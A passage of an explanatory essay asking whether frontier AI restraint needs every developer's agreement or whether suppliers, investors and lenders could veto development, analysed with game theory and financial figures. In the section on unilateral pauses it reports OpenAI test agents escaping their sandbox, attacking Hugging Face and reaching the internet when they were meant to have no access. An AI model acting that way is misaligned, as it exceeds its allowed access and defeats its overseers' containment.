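# Whether frontier AI development itself requires many actors' cooperation

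## What is the claim that one developer can build advanced AI but restraint takes everyone?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building the next ones. A handful of companies do most of that work in late 2026, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Chinese developers are narrowing the gap. Many of the people who build these systems fear that a model could help someone make a weapon, or that it could act against its makers' intentions in ways nobody can undo. People who work on AI policy therefore often ask whether anyone could slow the work down if it became too dangerous.

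The asymmetry claim is the common, pessimistic view that one developer can build dangerous AI alone, whereas restraint (deliberately slowing, pausing or not doing some AI development) needs the agreement of every actor able to build it. Critics reply with the dependence argument, which is that frontier AI also needs the cooperation of many people, from investors and chip makers to power companies, towns, engineers and governments, and that many of them could refuse.

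### What a frontier model takes to build

To make a model, a developer runs a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts text well. The developer then trains it further by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, which is called reinforcement learning. Both stages use enormous amounts of computing power, or compute. Over the past decade, models have improved fairly predictably as developers gave them more compute and data, so a developer who wants a better model knows to buy more of both. Better algorithms multiply the gain. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives an illustration in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for an "effective scaleup" of ninefold, or 81-fold over two years. A developer that pauses for a year can therefore expect to fall far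 behind.

Developers also have a newer motive, which is that one whose models could design their own successors might pull away from everyone else. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code.

All this has turned a software project into an industrial one. It depends on massive computing infrastructure, as Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes. Someone has to fund the work long before the finished model earns any money. Training needs many thousands of specialised chips, which few firms can design and fewer can manufacture. The chips sit in data centers with heavy cooling and very fast connections, which many developers rent from cloud providers. The largest data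 centers draw electricity on the scale of a gigawatt (a billion watts), roughly what a big nuclear reactor produces. Somebody must sell or lease the land for each data center, and local officials must usually approve the construction. The models need text, code and practice tasks to learn from. Developers also need researchers and engineers who know how to run training at this scale, and the pool of them is fairly small. Finally, a host government has to permit the work.

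### The claim, premise by premise

The asymmetry claim rests on four premises.

1. Several developers can each build frontier AI.
2. None of them needs the others' consent to go ahead.
3. If the result is dangerous, everyone bears the danger, whoever built it.
4. A developer that stops alone loses its place while the rest carry on.

If all four hold, one willing developer is enough to produce the danger, and preventing it takes a refusal from every one of them.

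Developers now make this argument themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training if its models' capabilities ran too far ahead of its safety measures. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". The new policy describes a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it adds that this has not happened yet. It now separates the measures it expects to take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to take the second group alone.

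In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). The statement describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (full text reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they did not ask for the slowdown itself.

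The claim is convenient for a company that would rather not stop developing advanced AI. That is a reason to examine its premises closely, though it doesn't make the claim false.

### The unilateralist's curse

The asymmetry can also arise without competition. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg derive a version of it for agents who care only about the common good.

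Suppose *N* such agents can each take some step alone. The step has a true value that nobody knows. Each agent forms an estimate, which is the true value plus a random error, and acts if the estimate comes out positive. Now let the step be a bad one, and let *p* be the probability that any given agent mistakes it for a good one. The probability that at least one of them does so, and acts, is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

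Because any one developer can go ahead alone, the most optimistic one decides for the whole group. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. None of them is reckless, since each judges correctly nine times in ten. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 19% with two developers and 88% with twenty.

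The formula assumes that developers' errors are independent, but those of AI developers surely aren't, because these developers read the same papers and hire one another's staff. If they all erred together, ten developers would be no more dangerous than one, and the 65% would fall to 10%. But the model also leaves out profit and rivalry, which raise each developer's *p*. So the 65% is an illustration of how fast small risks add up, not a forecast.

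Agents who understand the problem can correct for it by requiring a higher estimate of an action's value before they act. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues find that the best threshold for that estimate rises from zero for a lone agent to 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four, in units of the typical error. They propose a general "principle of conformity" against acting alone. A critical reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points to their concession that history does not clearly support the principle. People who acted without the group's consent have often turned out to be right.

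The paper also describes the reverse problem, which gets less attention. Some projects need everyone's cooperation, so any one agent can block them, as any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. The same mathematics applies. Suppose a frontier model needs ten irreplaceable suppliers, each of which independently refuses with probability 0.1. All ten agree only 35% of the time, so the project fails with the same 65% probability as before. But if each supplier had an independent backup that was equally likely to refuse, the project would go ahead about 90% of the time. The side that needs only one volunteer has the advantage, and whether that is the builders or the refusers depends on facts about the industry.

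### Stopping oneself and stopping the field

"Restraint takes everyone" runs together two different acts. A company can restrain itself without asking anybody, and OpenAI did so in 2026.

That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models. OpenAI then halted part of its training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the pause covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. As of 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. Besides the break-in, OpenAI cited early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its internal rules. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI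 training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products continued throughout and that OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety.

OpenAI paused training again in September. According to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026), an agent that was supposed to have no internet access had found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. Training resumed on 1 October, after what BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) described as a tightening of security.

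No rival had to agree to any of this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that his company "will act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). But the pauses were short and partial, and OpenAI had selfish reasons to stop because its own security had just failed. They are poor evidence that a developer could withstand a year-long pause.

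They also did not bind anyone else, and the asymmetry claim is strongest when it concerns restraint of the whole field. Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro had made this point in June, in an essay that called for a way to slow or pause frontier development collectively, according to Quartz (2026). In a passage quoted in *What's Happening Now*, they wrote that one laboratory could pause immediately, but "it would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish much less than a joint pause.

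Even restraint across the whole field requires only the developers at or near the frontier and the governments that could make them comply, not everyone. Dean Ball of OpenAI, one of the signers thezvi quotes, thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with. A long pause would probably need more parties than a short one, because developers who are now behind would have time to catch up.

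The premise that the rest would carry on also deserves some doubt. Axios calls the developers' situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, questions whether AI fits that description. In her simplest game, two players choose whether to build. Building costs 1, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other, so building always pays. Then she adds a 50% chance that any building at all ends in disaster, in which case both players lose 10 and nobody wins anything. The average payoffs become:

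| | Other builds | Other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

The best move is now to copy the other player. With the same payoffs, building is always best when the chance of disaster is below 45%, and holding back is always best when it is above 90%. Grace stresses that the numbers are invented, and most developers would put the real risk well under 45%. Between 45% and 90%, restraint requires both players, but neither has a reason to cheat as long as each can see what the other is doing. Anthropic describes itself as this kind of player. According to heise online's *Skynet scenario*, it expects it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

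### The dependence argument

The discussion so far covers only developers' dealings with one another. A developer does not need its rivals' consent to build advanced AI, but it does need its suppliers', and the dependence argument starts from that need.

Jeffrey Heninger illustrates the argument with a thought experiment. He distinguishes horizontal integration, where companies that do the same job merge, from vertical integration, where one company takes over successive stages of production. He imagines an AI industry with complete horizontal integration and no vertical integration, in which one company makes the chips, another makes the operating systems, a third collects the training data, a fourth trains the basic models and a fifth refines them for use. Any one of the five could slow the other four if it became cautious, because they could not turn to a competitor for what it supplies.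 If a single company owned all five stages, there would be no race, but the outcome would depend on that company's judgment. Heninger notes that antitrust law tends to push the other way, since it treats mergers between competitors as the problem and mergers along the supply chain as mostly acceptable.

He concedes that none of his five monopolists could completely stop further progress, because there is more than one way to make it. A developer that cannot buy new chips can still look for better algorithms to run on its old ones. Monopoly is also the most favourable case for the argument. Real developers can choose among competing suppliers for many inputs, and some already own several stages of the supply chain.

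Grace argues from history that restraint is ordinary and that the world leaves most possible technologies alone, including some valuable ones. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Geneticists organised a moratorium on some of their own early experiments with recombinant DNA. Countries with little else in common have barely pursued human cloning, and she knows of no explicit agreement among them. Technologies can also be neglected without anyone objecting to them. Alexander Fleming noticed mold's effect on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. Her suggestions for AI include persuading researchers, funders and hardware makers to stop helping, and reducing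 the supply of compute through regulation or sellers' own choices. She also objects to the habit of treating temporary delays as worthless.

Her examples show that slowing happens. They are weaker evidence about suppliers, because in most of them a regulator or a profession maintained the restraint, and a supplier's refusal had little to do with it. The economic forces against slowing have also grown since she wrote in December 2022. Axios describes the AI buildout as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, with roughly 40% of the stock market tied to it. Spending on that scale gives many people a reason to keep the work going, but it also means that developers need far more from outsiders than they did when frontier models cost less.

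Two questions determine how strong the dependence argument is. The first is whether a single refusal could stop the work. It might only delay the work and make it more expensive until the developer finds a substitute, in which case several suppliers would have to refuse together. The second is whether the people who could stop the work would do so for the sake of safety, given that most of them are paid to help.

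## When does depending on someone give them a veto?

A developer needs every kind of input, but only one willing supplier of each. It cannot train a model without electricity, however many chips it has, but it needs only one of fifty landowners to sell. Development stops only if every supplier of at least one input refuses. One refusal is enough when an input has a sole supplier, but when it has fifty, all fifty must refuse, so restraint again requires many actors to agree, as in the asymmetry claim.

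Those fifty landowners are in much the same position as rival developers. If one refuses alone, a neighbour makes the sale and the data center still gets built. The dependence argument therefore works only for inputs that have few suppliers, or whose suppliers would refuse together, however many people help the developer.

### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose an input has *n* suppliers, and each refuses with probability *q*, independently of the others. All of them refuse with probability *q*^*n*, so the developer finds at least one willing supplier with probability 1 − *q*^*n*. It has to manage this for every input, so the probability that development proceeds is

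*P* = ∏ (1 − *q*^*n*),

where ∏ means multiplying together one such factor for each input. Engineers use the same arithmetic for machines. They say that parts which must all work are in series, and that parts which can stand in for one another are in parallel. Notes from the University of Texas describe a stereo that needs its CD player, its amplifier and both speakers. Each part is 97 to 99% reliable, but the whole stereo is only 92% reliable.

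Now take four inputs with 1, 2, 5 and 50 suppliers, and let *q* be 0.1. The four factors are 0.9, 0.99, 0.99999 and 1 − 10⁻⁵⁰, so development proceeds with probability 0.89. The sole supplier accounts for 10 points of the 11% chance that it doesn't. Adding a second supplier of that input would raise the chance of proceeding to 98%, while adding fifty more suppliers of the input that already has 50 would make almost no difference.

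If all 58 suppliers in the example held a true veto, development would proceed with probability 0.9^58, or about 0.2%. So if we know only that a project relies on 58 companies, its chance of going ahead could be 89% or almost zero.

The formula assumes that any one supplier could meet the developer's whole need, which is often false for large orders. Suppose the developer needs the full output of three of the five suppliers of some input. Any three refusals block the developer, and the chance of at least three refusals is about 0.9%, compared with 0.001% if one supplier were enough. Suppliers of a scarce input therefore have more power than the number of firms suggests.

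### Blocking sets and pivotal suppliers

Mathematicians study this kind of structure as a simple game. Each group of players is either winning, meaning it can carry a decision, or losing, and adding players to a winning group never makes it a losing one. *The topology of simple games* (Valentiner and Volić, 2025) gives an example that matches the case of two inputs with two suppliers each. It has four players, and a group wins if it contains at least one of the first two and at least one of the last two. The first two players can block together, because the other two cannot win without them, but neither can block alone. A sole supplier is a vetoer, meaning a player without whom no group can win.

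A blocking set is a group whose joint refusal stops development because no substitute remains. The worked example has four minimal blocking sets, one for each input, each made up of all the suppliers of that input. The developer has 1 × 2 × 5 × 50 = 500 different minimal teams to choose from. Every simple game has a dual, whose winning groups are the ones that can block the original, and Valentiner and Volić note that "and" and "or" change places between the two. Because the developer needs at least one supplier of every input, refusers can block it if they include every supplier of any one input.

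Blocking sets describe groups, but a supplier deciding whether to refuse wants to know whether its own choice matters. An actor is pivotal when its choice changes the outcome, given what the others do. Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, turned this idea into a measure of power. If players join a coalition one at a time, one player's arrival will turn it from losing to winning. A player's index is the share of all possible orders in which it is that player. The index ignores how likely anyone is to refuse, so it measures the power that a player's position gives. The table shows the index for the worked example, next to figures that keep *q* at 0.1.

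| Suppliers of the input | Chance that all of them refuse | Chance that one supplier's choice decides the outcome | Shapley–Shubik index of each supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 99% | 62% |
| 2 | 1% | 9% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.009% | 1.5% |
| 50 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.0007% |

The fifty suppliers of the crowded input together have 0.04% of the power, and the sole supplier has more than everyone else combined. Shapley and Shubik note in a footnote that, in general, when every part of a committee system must approve, making one part easier to block increases its share of the total power.

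A supplier that cares about the common good, and thinks the others do too, can also learn from the fact that its refusal would be decisive. Bostrom and colleagues advise anyone who could spoil a project alone to consider the case in which their refusal would decide the outcome, which is the case in which everyone else thought the project worth doing. A sole supplier about to refuse should therefore ask whether it is simply the most pessimistic judge of everyone involved. But when fifty suppliers compete, one supplier's refusal decides the outcome only if the other forty-nine have already refused, which is good evidence that refusing is right.

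### Why common causes matter more than numbers

The chance that all fifty suppliers refuse is tiny if they decide independently, but something such as a national law could make them all refuse together. If there is a 5% chance of that, the probability that development proceeds falls from 0.89 to about 0.85 (0.89 × 0.95). Independent decisions would produce a 5% chance of joint refusal only if each supplier had a 94% chance of refusing.

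Reliability engineers learned from backup systems that components meant to back each other up can fail together. TU Berlin's *System Reliability* calls independence "a modeling assumption, not a physical law" and gives the example of components that share a power supply. *Common Cause Failures* (2005), a set of course notes, calculates the effect for ten interchangeable components that each fail 1% of the time. If they fail independently, the probability that all ten fail together is 10^−20. If one failure in a hundred comes from a cause that disables all ten, that probability rises to 10^−4. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, reports from operating experience that common causes contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems at power plants, because they can defeat built-in redundancy. A developer with many alternative suppliers has the same kind of redundancy.

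In simple games, players who always act together form a block, which Valentiner and Volić treat as a single player. A law that binds fifty suppliers makes them one player, and since nobody else supplies the input, that player has a veto. The number of actors therefore depends on whether one counts organisations or countries. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration in the AI industry with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized players that would produce the same concentration. For the organisations that released frontier models in 2025, the index was about 490, equivalent to some twenty equal players. But Chinese organisations released 48% of those models and American ones 41%, so counting by country gives the equivalent of about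 two and a half.

Correlation between suppliers' decisions makes a block more likely within an input that has many suppliers, because all of them must refuse, but less likely across inputs, where each additional independent decision is another chance of a block. If all 58 suppliers held vetoes but always made the same choice, development would proceed with probability 90%, compared with 0.2% if they chose independently. Suppliers also share reasons to agree, most obviously that developers pay well. For the dependence argument to work, every supplier of some input must share a reason to refuse, such as a law, a union's decision or the aftermath of a serious accident.

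### Five tests of a veto

A refusal amounts to a veto over frontier AI if it passes five tests.

1. The developer has no substitute. Nobody else can supply the input at a tolerable cost and delay.
2. The supplier has the legal authority to refuse, so no contract, regulator or court can make it deliver.
3. The supplier can bear the cost of refusing, including lost sales, lawsuits and retaliation.
4. The refusal outlasts the developer's efforts to get round it. The supplier has to hold out for as long as restraint is needed, and finding or building a replacement has to take longer than that.
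5. The refusal reaches the whole field, not just one company or site.

The last test is easy to overlook because stopping one well-known company looks like a success, even if its competitors continue. Suppose three developers each rely on a separate set of suppliers like the one in the worked example. Refusals stop each developer 11% of the time, but they stop all three only about 0.13% of the time. If all three instead share the same sole supplier, its refusal alone stops them all 10% of the time. A supplier can therefore veto the whole field only if all the competing developers depend on it, and the dependence argument is strongest for such suppliers.

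Few suppliers are likely to pass all five tests. Those that fall short can still cause a delay, raise the price or attach conditions.

### Delay

When a supplier refuses to supply a developer, the work stops once the developer's stock runs out, and resumes when the supplier gives in or a replacement arrives, whichever comes first. If the developer has six months of stock and would need two years to find another source, a permanent refusal halts the work for eighteen months. A one-year refusal halts it for six months, and a three-month refusal doesn't halt it at all. If a replacement is possible, then, even a permanent refusal only delays the work, though eighteen months may be long enough for safety researchers to solve a particular problem.

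China's restrictions on rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets among other things, show how much timing matters. In April 2025 China restricted exports of heavy rare earths and permanent magnets. Within weeks, according to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, carmakers in the United States, Europe and Japan reported disruptions that threatened to halt domestic manufacturing. The Trump administration quickly negotiated a 90-day truce.

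An earlier attempt, China's 2010 embargo on rare earths for Japan, looks much weaker in hindsight. Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, treat it as a best case for effective sanctions, yet find that market adjustments kept down the cost to Japan. *Trade and industrial policy in supply chains*, which studies China's wider restrictions that year, concludes that withholding an input can push foreign industries to develop new technology, sometimes so successfully that they end up better off. The earlier and later episodes differ in more than timing, but both fit a pattern in which a refusal hurts most at the start, before buyers have had time to adapt.

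How long it takes to adapt to losing a sole supplier depends partly on why it is the only one. Akimitsu reports that China mines 69% of the world's rare earths but processes 90% of them, and that refining tends to be more concentrated than mining for other minerals too. Others can build refining capacity, given time and money, so a supplier that relies on its lead in refining begins to lose its veto when it first uses it.

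### Price

When an input has many suppliers and some refuse to sell, the rest can charge more. How much this raises the buyer's costs depends on the input's share of total cost. Akimitsu sets out the standard result that a small percentage rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by that percentage times the input's cost share. If quantities stay the same, tripling the price of an input that makes up 40% of a data center's cost adds 80% to the total, which could end the project, while tripling the price of one that makes up 1% adds 2%.

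A rise in the price of a cheap input does almost no harm, but a complete cut-off can stop production no matter how much buyers are willing to pay. Akimitsu's main example is gallium, a metal that makes up a negligible part of the cost of the chips that need it. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium. It began requiring export licences for the metal in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

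The same arithmetic makes refusal harder for a supplier that wants to make money. If an input makes up 0.1% of a developer's costs, the developer could pay a hundred times the usual price and its total costs would rise by only about 10%. Rich developers can therefore overcome many would-be vetoes by paying more. A supplier that refuses for the sake of safety has to keep turning such offers down. This bears on the third test, since the cost of refusing includes whatever the developer would pay to avoid the refusal.

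### Conditions

A supplier can also attach conditions to its sales. In October 2025 China extended its licensing requirements to more rare earths and to the technology for processing them. Carnegie China (2025), a research center, argues that regulating exports rather than banning them lets Beijing shape how other countries and companies adapt. China later suspended its newest controls as part of a deal with the United States. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that in November 2026 China extended the suspension by only two months. The short extension keeps the threat of restoring the controls available for the next round of talks.

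Companies have similar tools. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists licensing terms, technical interfaces, the allocation of scarce capacity and the choice of which customers to support. A supplier could use any of these for safety, for instance by selling only to developers who let outsiders test their models. The supplier would keep its revenue, and the developer would have less reason to look for a replacement than after a flat refusal. But a condition is only as strong as the supplier's threat to refuse the sale, so a developer that can easily buy elsewhere will ignore terms it dislikes.

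### Hard cases

A monopolist seems to pass the first test by definition, but it can fail the second if it loses the right to refuse. SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries the messages that banks around the world use to arrange payments. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, recount how it refused to admit France's postal service, La Poste, on the grounds that La Poste was not a traditional bank. In 1997 the European Commission decided that SWIFT held a monopoly and therefore had to give open access. A sole supplier to AI developers could face the same objection if it refused to sell, particularly if its government wanted the work to continue. When a state can compel a supplier either to deliver or to stop, the state holds the veto rather than the supplier.

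States have to meet the legal test too. Farrell and Newman argue that a government can exploit a chokepoint only if it has jurisdiction over it and institutions that allow it to cut others off. The United States has jurisdiction over much of the internet's infrastructure, which it has used to gather information. But in 2019, when they were writing, it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be shut out of the network. It could help cut countries off from SWIFT, but only if its allies agreed. When countries share control of a chokepoint, they form a blocking set only together.

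A supplier that has already delivered is harder to classify. A chipmaker may have no competitor and be free to refuse the next order, but its customers can keep using the chips they bought last year. Its refusal would limit growth without stopping current work. In Anthropic's illustration of a ninefold yearly gain, a complete halt to new chips would still leave the threefold gain from algorithms, or somewhat less if researchers ran short of chips for experiments. The chipmaker may keep some power through repairs and software updates, but this is much weaker than being able to refuse a first sale.

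A developer uses electricity, rented compute and labour as they are supplied, so the suppliers can disrupt work already under way, which a chip maker or landowner mostly cannot do after a sale. If a utility cuts off a site that has no generators of its own, a training run there stops the same day, and if engineers walk out, the developer loses their labour. These suppliers may still fail the other tests, since a utility may have a legal duty to serve its customers and a developer can hire new engineers.

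## Could investors and lenders stop frontier AI?

A developer needs money to pay for chips, electricity and staff, so anyone who could cut off its money could cut off those inputs too. But money is the easiest input to replace, because one investor's dollar buys the same things as another's. An investor or lender's refusal to fund a developer matters only when the developer's own income and its remaining funders cannot cover what it wants to spend.

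### The scale of the spending

Most of the money passes through the hyperscalers, the companies that build and run very large data centers. The credit-rating agency Moody's follows six US companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company. It expects their capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets such as buildings and chips) to reach $800 billion in 2026 and pass $1 trillion in 2027, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026). In January, Moody's had projected that the same six companies would spend about $500 billion on data centers during the year (Capacity, 2026). Not all of this is for frontier AI, since the same data centers also run ordinary cloud services.

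The six companies generated $644 billion of cash, after paying dividends, in the twelve months to June. That would cover about 80% of their capital spending for 2026. Without borrowing, they could still spend roughly 55% more than the $416 billion that Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives for hyperscalers in 2025. If all lenders had refused, the buildout would therefore have grown more slowly, but it would not have shrunk.

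That sum pools the six companies' money, which makes the weaker ones look stronger than they are. Google recently had its first quarter of negative free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) since it went public in 2004, according to the newsletter Interconnected. Meta's free cash flow fell by more than 90% in a quarter, while Amazon's and Microsoft's stayed positive. In *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), the rating agency S&P Global Ratings forecasts negative free cash flow across the six largest hyperscalers in both 2026 and 2027. Lenders had less influence in earlier years, when these companies paid for data centers out of profits.

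### Which developers could do without outside money

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI researchers work inside companies that earn large sums from other businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent. The figures below for the third quarter of 2026 come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The figures for new funding come from *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

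| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter | $10bn | $17bn |
| Adjusted operating result | −$10.9bn | about +$2.5bn |
| New money, November 2026 | $11bn from private investors | about $117bn from a stock market listing and a private share sale |

Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales. Even so, OpenAI spends about two dollars for every dollar it earns, while Anthropic roughly breaks even.

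OpenAI could not continue at its present scale without outside capital. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that the company expected to burn $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027. The $11 billion it raised in November would last about five months at the 2026 rate and just over two months at the 2027 rate. OpenAI has put off any stock market listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

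OpenAI would probably survive if investors and lenders refused to fund it, but as a much smaller research company. The research firm Sacra puts OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, at 33%. On revenue of $40 billion a year, that leaves about $13 billion for research, staff and everything else. OpenAI spent roughly $25 billion on those things in 2025, assuming the same margin and using the audited accounts described in Republic World's *Leaked OpenAI Financials Reveal $34 Billion Spend and Massive Annual Losses*. A total refusal would therefore cut its research budget to perhaps half the 2025 level while its rivals were increasing theirs.

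Anthropic would be much harder to stop by withholding money. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same period, but $72.4 billion of that is an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that investors can convert into shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the prospectus that the company already had $131 billion on hand. With the proceeds of the November listing, it has close to $250 billion.

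Investors had their best chance to refuse Anthropic before that listing, but they bought shares instead. The public offering alone raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Like chip suppliers, investors have far less power once they have delivered. Anthropic will still need more money, because its commitments to buy compute total roughly $800 billion by Mowshowitz's count, over three times its cash. If revenue grows too slowly to pay for those commitments, investors will have another chance to refuse.

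If all outside funding stopped at once, OpenAI would suffer first, Anthropic might have years to adjust, and Google would suffer least. Frontier AI development would continue, but at fewer companies.

### Applying the five tests to each source of money

Each source of money fails at least one of the five tests of a veto, which concern substitutes, legal authority, cost, duration and reach.

Hyperscalers can pay for frontier research with their own cash. Google, for example, doesn't need to persuade any outsider to fund its work, so no outside investor or lender can stop it by refusing. Alphabet's managers could cut off the funding, and no bank could easily replace it, but that would be a developer restraining itself, and it would stop only one company's work.

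Venture and sovereign funds can decline to invest and lose only the profit they might have made. But a fund that stays out of a popular round leaves more shares for the next fund, which may care less about safety. Few private investors can put in tens of billions of dollars, however, so a handful of the richest funds could together block a round that large, at least until the developer turned to the stock market.

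**Bond markets and private credit.** Bonds let a company borrow from many investors, while private-credit funds lend directly, often for a single project. US hyperscalers issued $115 billion of debt in the first quarter of 2026, against $70 billion in all of 2025, according to Fi-Desk's *Ratings & Analysis*. Bondholders who dislike a borrower usually ask for a higher interest rate, which hardly deters a company this rich. If the six companies borrowed the $156 billion gap between their cash and their 2026 capital spending, an extra percentage point of interest would cost them about $1.6 billion a year, or 0.2% of that spending. A lender has more power over a single data center whose builder has little money of its own. Moody's expects much of the risk to fall on the banks, private-credit funds and other investors who finance such projects. They could stop a site by refusing to finance it,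 but the hyperscaler that planned to rent it might still find another.

**Some suppliers also invest in their customers.** Zinner reports that Broadcom sells Anthropic computing equipment, offers it financing that can help pay for the equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. Google invested about $10 billion in the same share sale. A supplier like this could refuse both to sell and to lend, which gives it more leverage than an ordinary shareholder. But it fails the third test more badly than any other investor, because it would lose the equipment sale and damage the value of its own shares if it withheld the loan.

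**Public shareholders.** Most trading in a company's shares is between investors, so shareholders who sell in protest pass their shares to other investors and take no money from the company. A lower share price does hurt a company that plans to issue more stock. If the price halves, the company must issue twice as many shares to raise the same amount. This would hurt OpenAI, which is still selling shares to fund its losses, but it is a distant concern for Anthropic.

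### What investors' rights are worth

Investors who have already paid may still hold some formal power over how the company behaves, most directly through a seat on the board. Before its listing, Anthropic's board had seven seats. Holders of preferred shares, the class that outside investors typically buy, chose one director, ordinary shareholders chose two, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, chose four. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the investors' director had few special powers left in the company's charter. An earlier version had required certain decisions to have the support of either that director or 61% of the board, but even under that rule five of the seven directors could go ahead without the investors' director.

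The listing gave outside shareholders even less control. Anthropic created five classes of stock and sold only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, while the trust elects most of the board. The founders' share is enough to win any vote that a simple majority decides, so every other shareholder has a Shapley–Shubik index of zero in those votes, however much stock it buys.

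The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the extra votes were meant to insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure. If the founders decided to pause, shareholders angry about the lost revenue could not outvote them, but shareholders who wanted a pause could not impose one either. Restraint at Anthropic therefore depends on seven people and a trust. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a sign that they will not slow down alone, since it presents pacing as something the whole industry has to do together.

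Founder control also weakens shareholder resolutions, which are proposals that investors put to a vote at a company's annual meeting. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so a resolution he opposes cannot pass. In the United States, most resolutions are advisory, so managers may ignore even one that passes. A February 2024 proposal at Apple asked only for a report on how the company used AI and what ethical guidelines it followed. It won 37.5% of the vote, a high share for a proposal that management opposed. A large protest vote can embarrass a company or signal that its next share sale will be harder, but it cannot halt a training run.

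Staged payments give investors more leverage because they still hold the money. Zinner reports that Anthropic can ask Google for another $10 billion of financing, subject to conditions. An investor could use staged payments to promote safety by releasing each one only after outside testers had examined the latest model. Investors have already used them for other purposes. In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, reserved the right to halve a planned investment of up to $40 billion if OpenAI failed to restructure as a more conventional business, which also required approval from state officials. This gave OpenAI a strong financial reason to loosen its nonprofit's control.

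Lenders can use covenants in a similar way. These are promises written into a loan, such as a limit on further borrowing, and a borrower that breaks one may have to repay early. A lender could write a covenant about security or model testing, but a developer with several offers can choose a loan without one. A lender also wants the borrower to earn enough to repay, and a developer that pauses earns less. Shareholders have shown the same bias. During OpenAI's leadership crisis in November 2023, investors pressed for the return of the chief executive whom the board had dismissed.

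### Insurers as a possible gate

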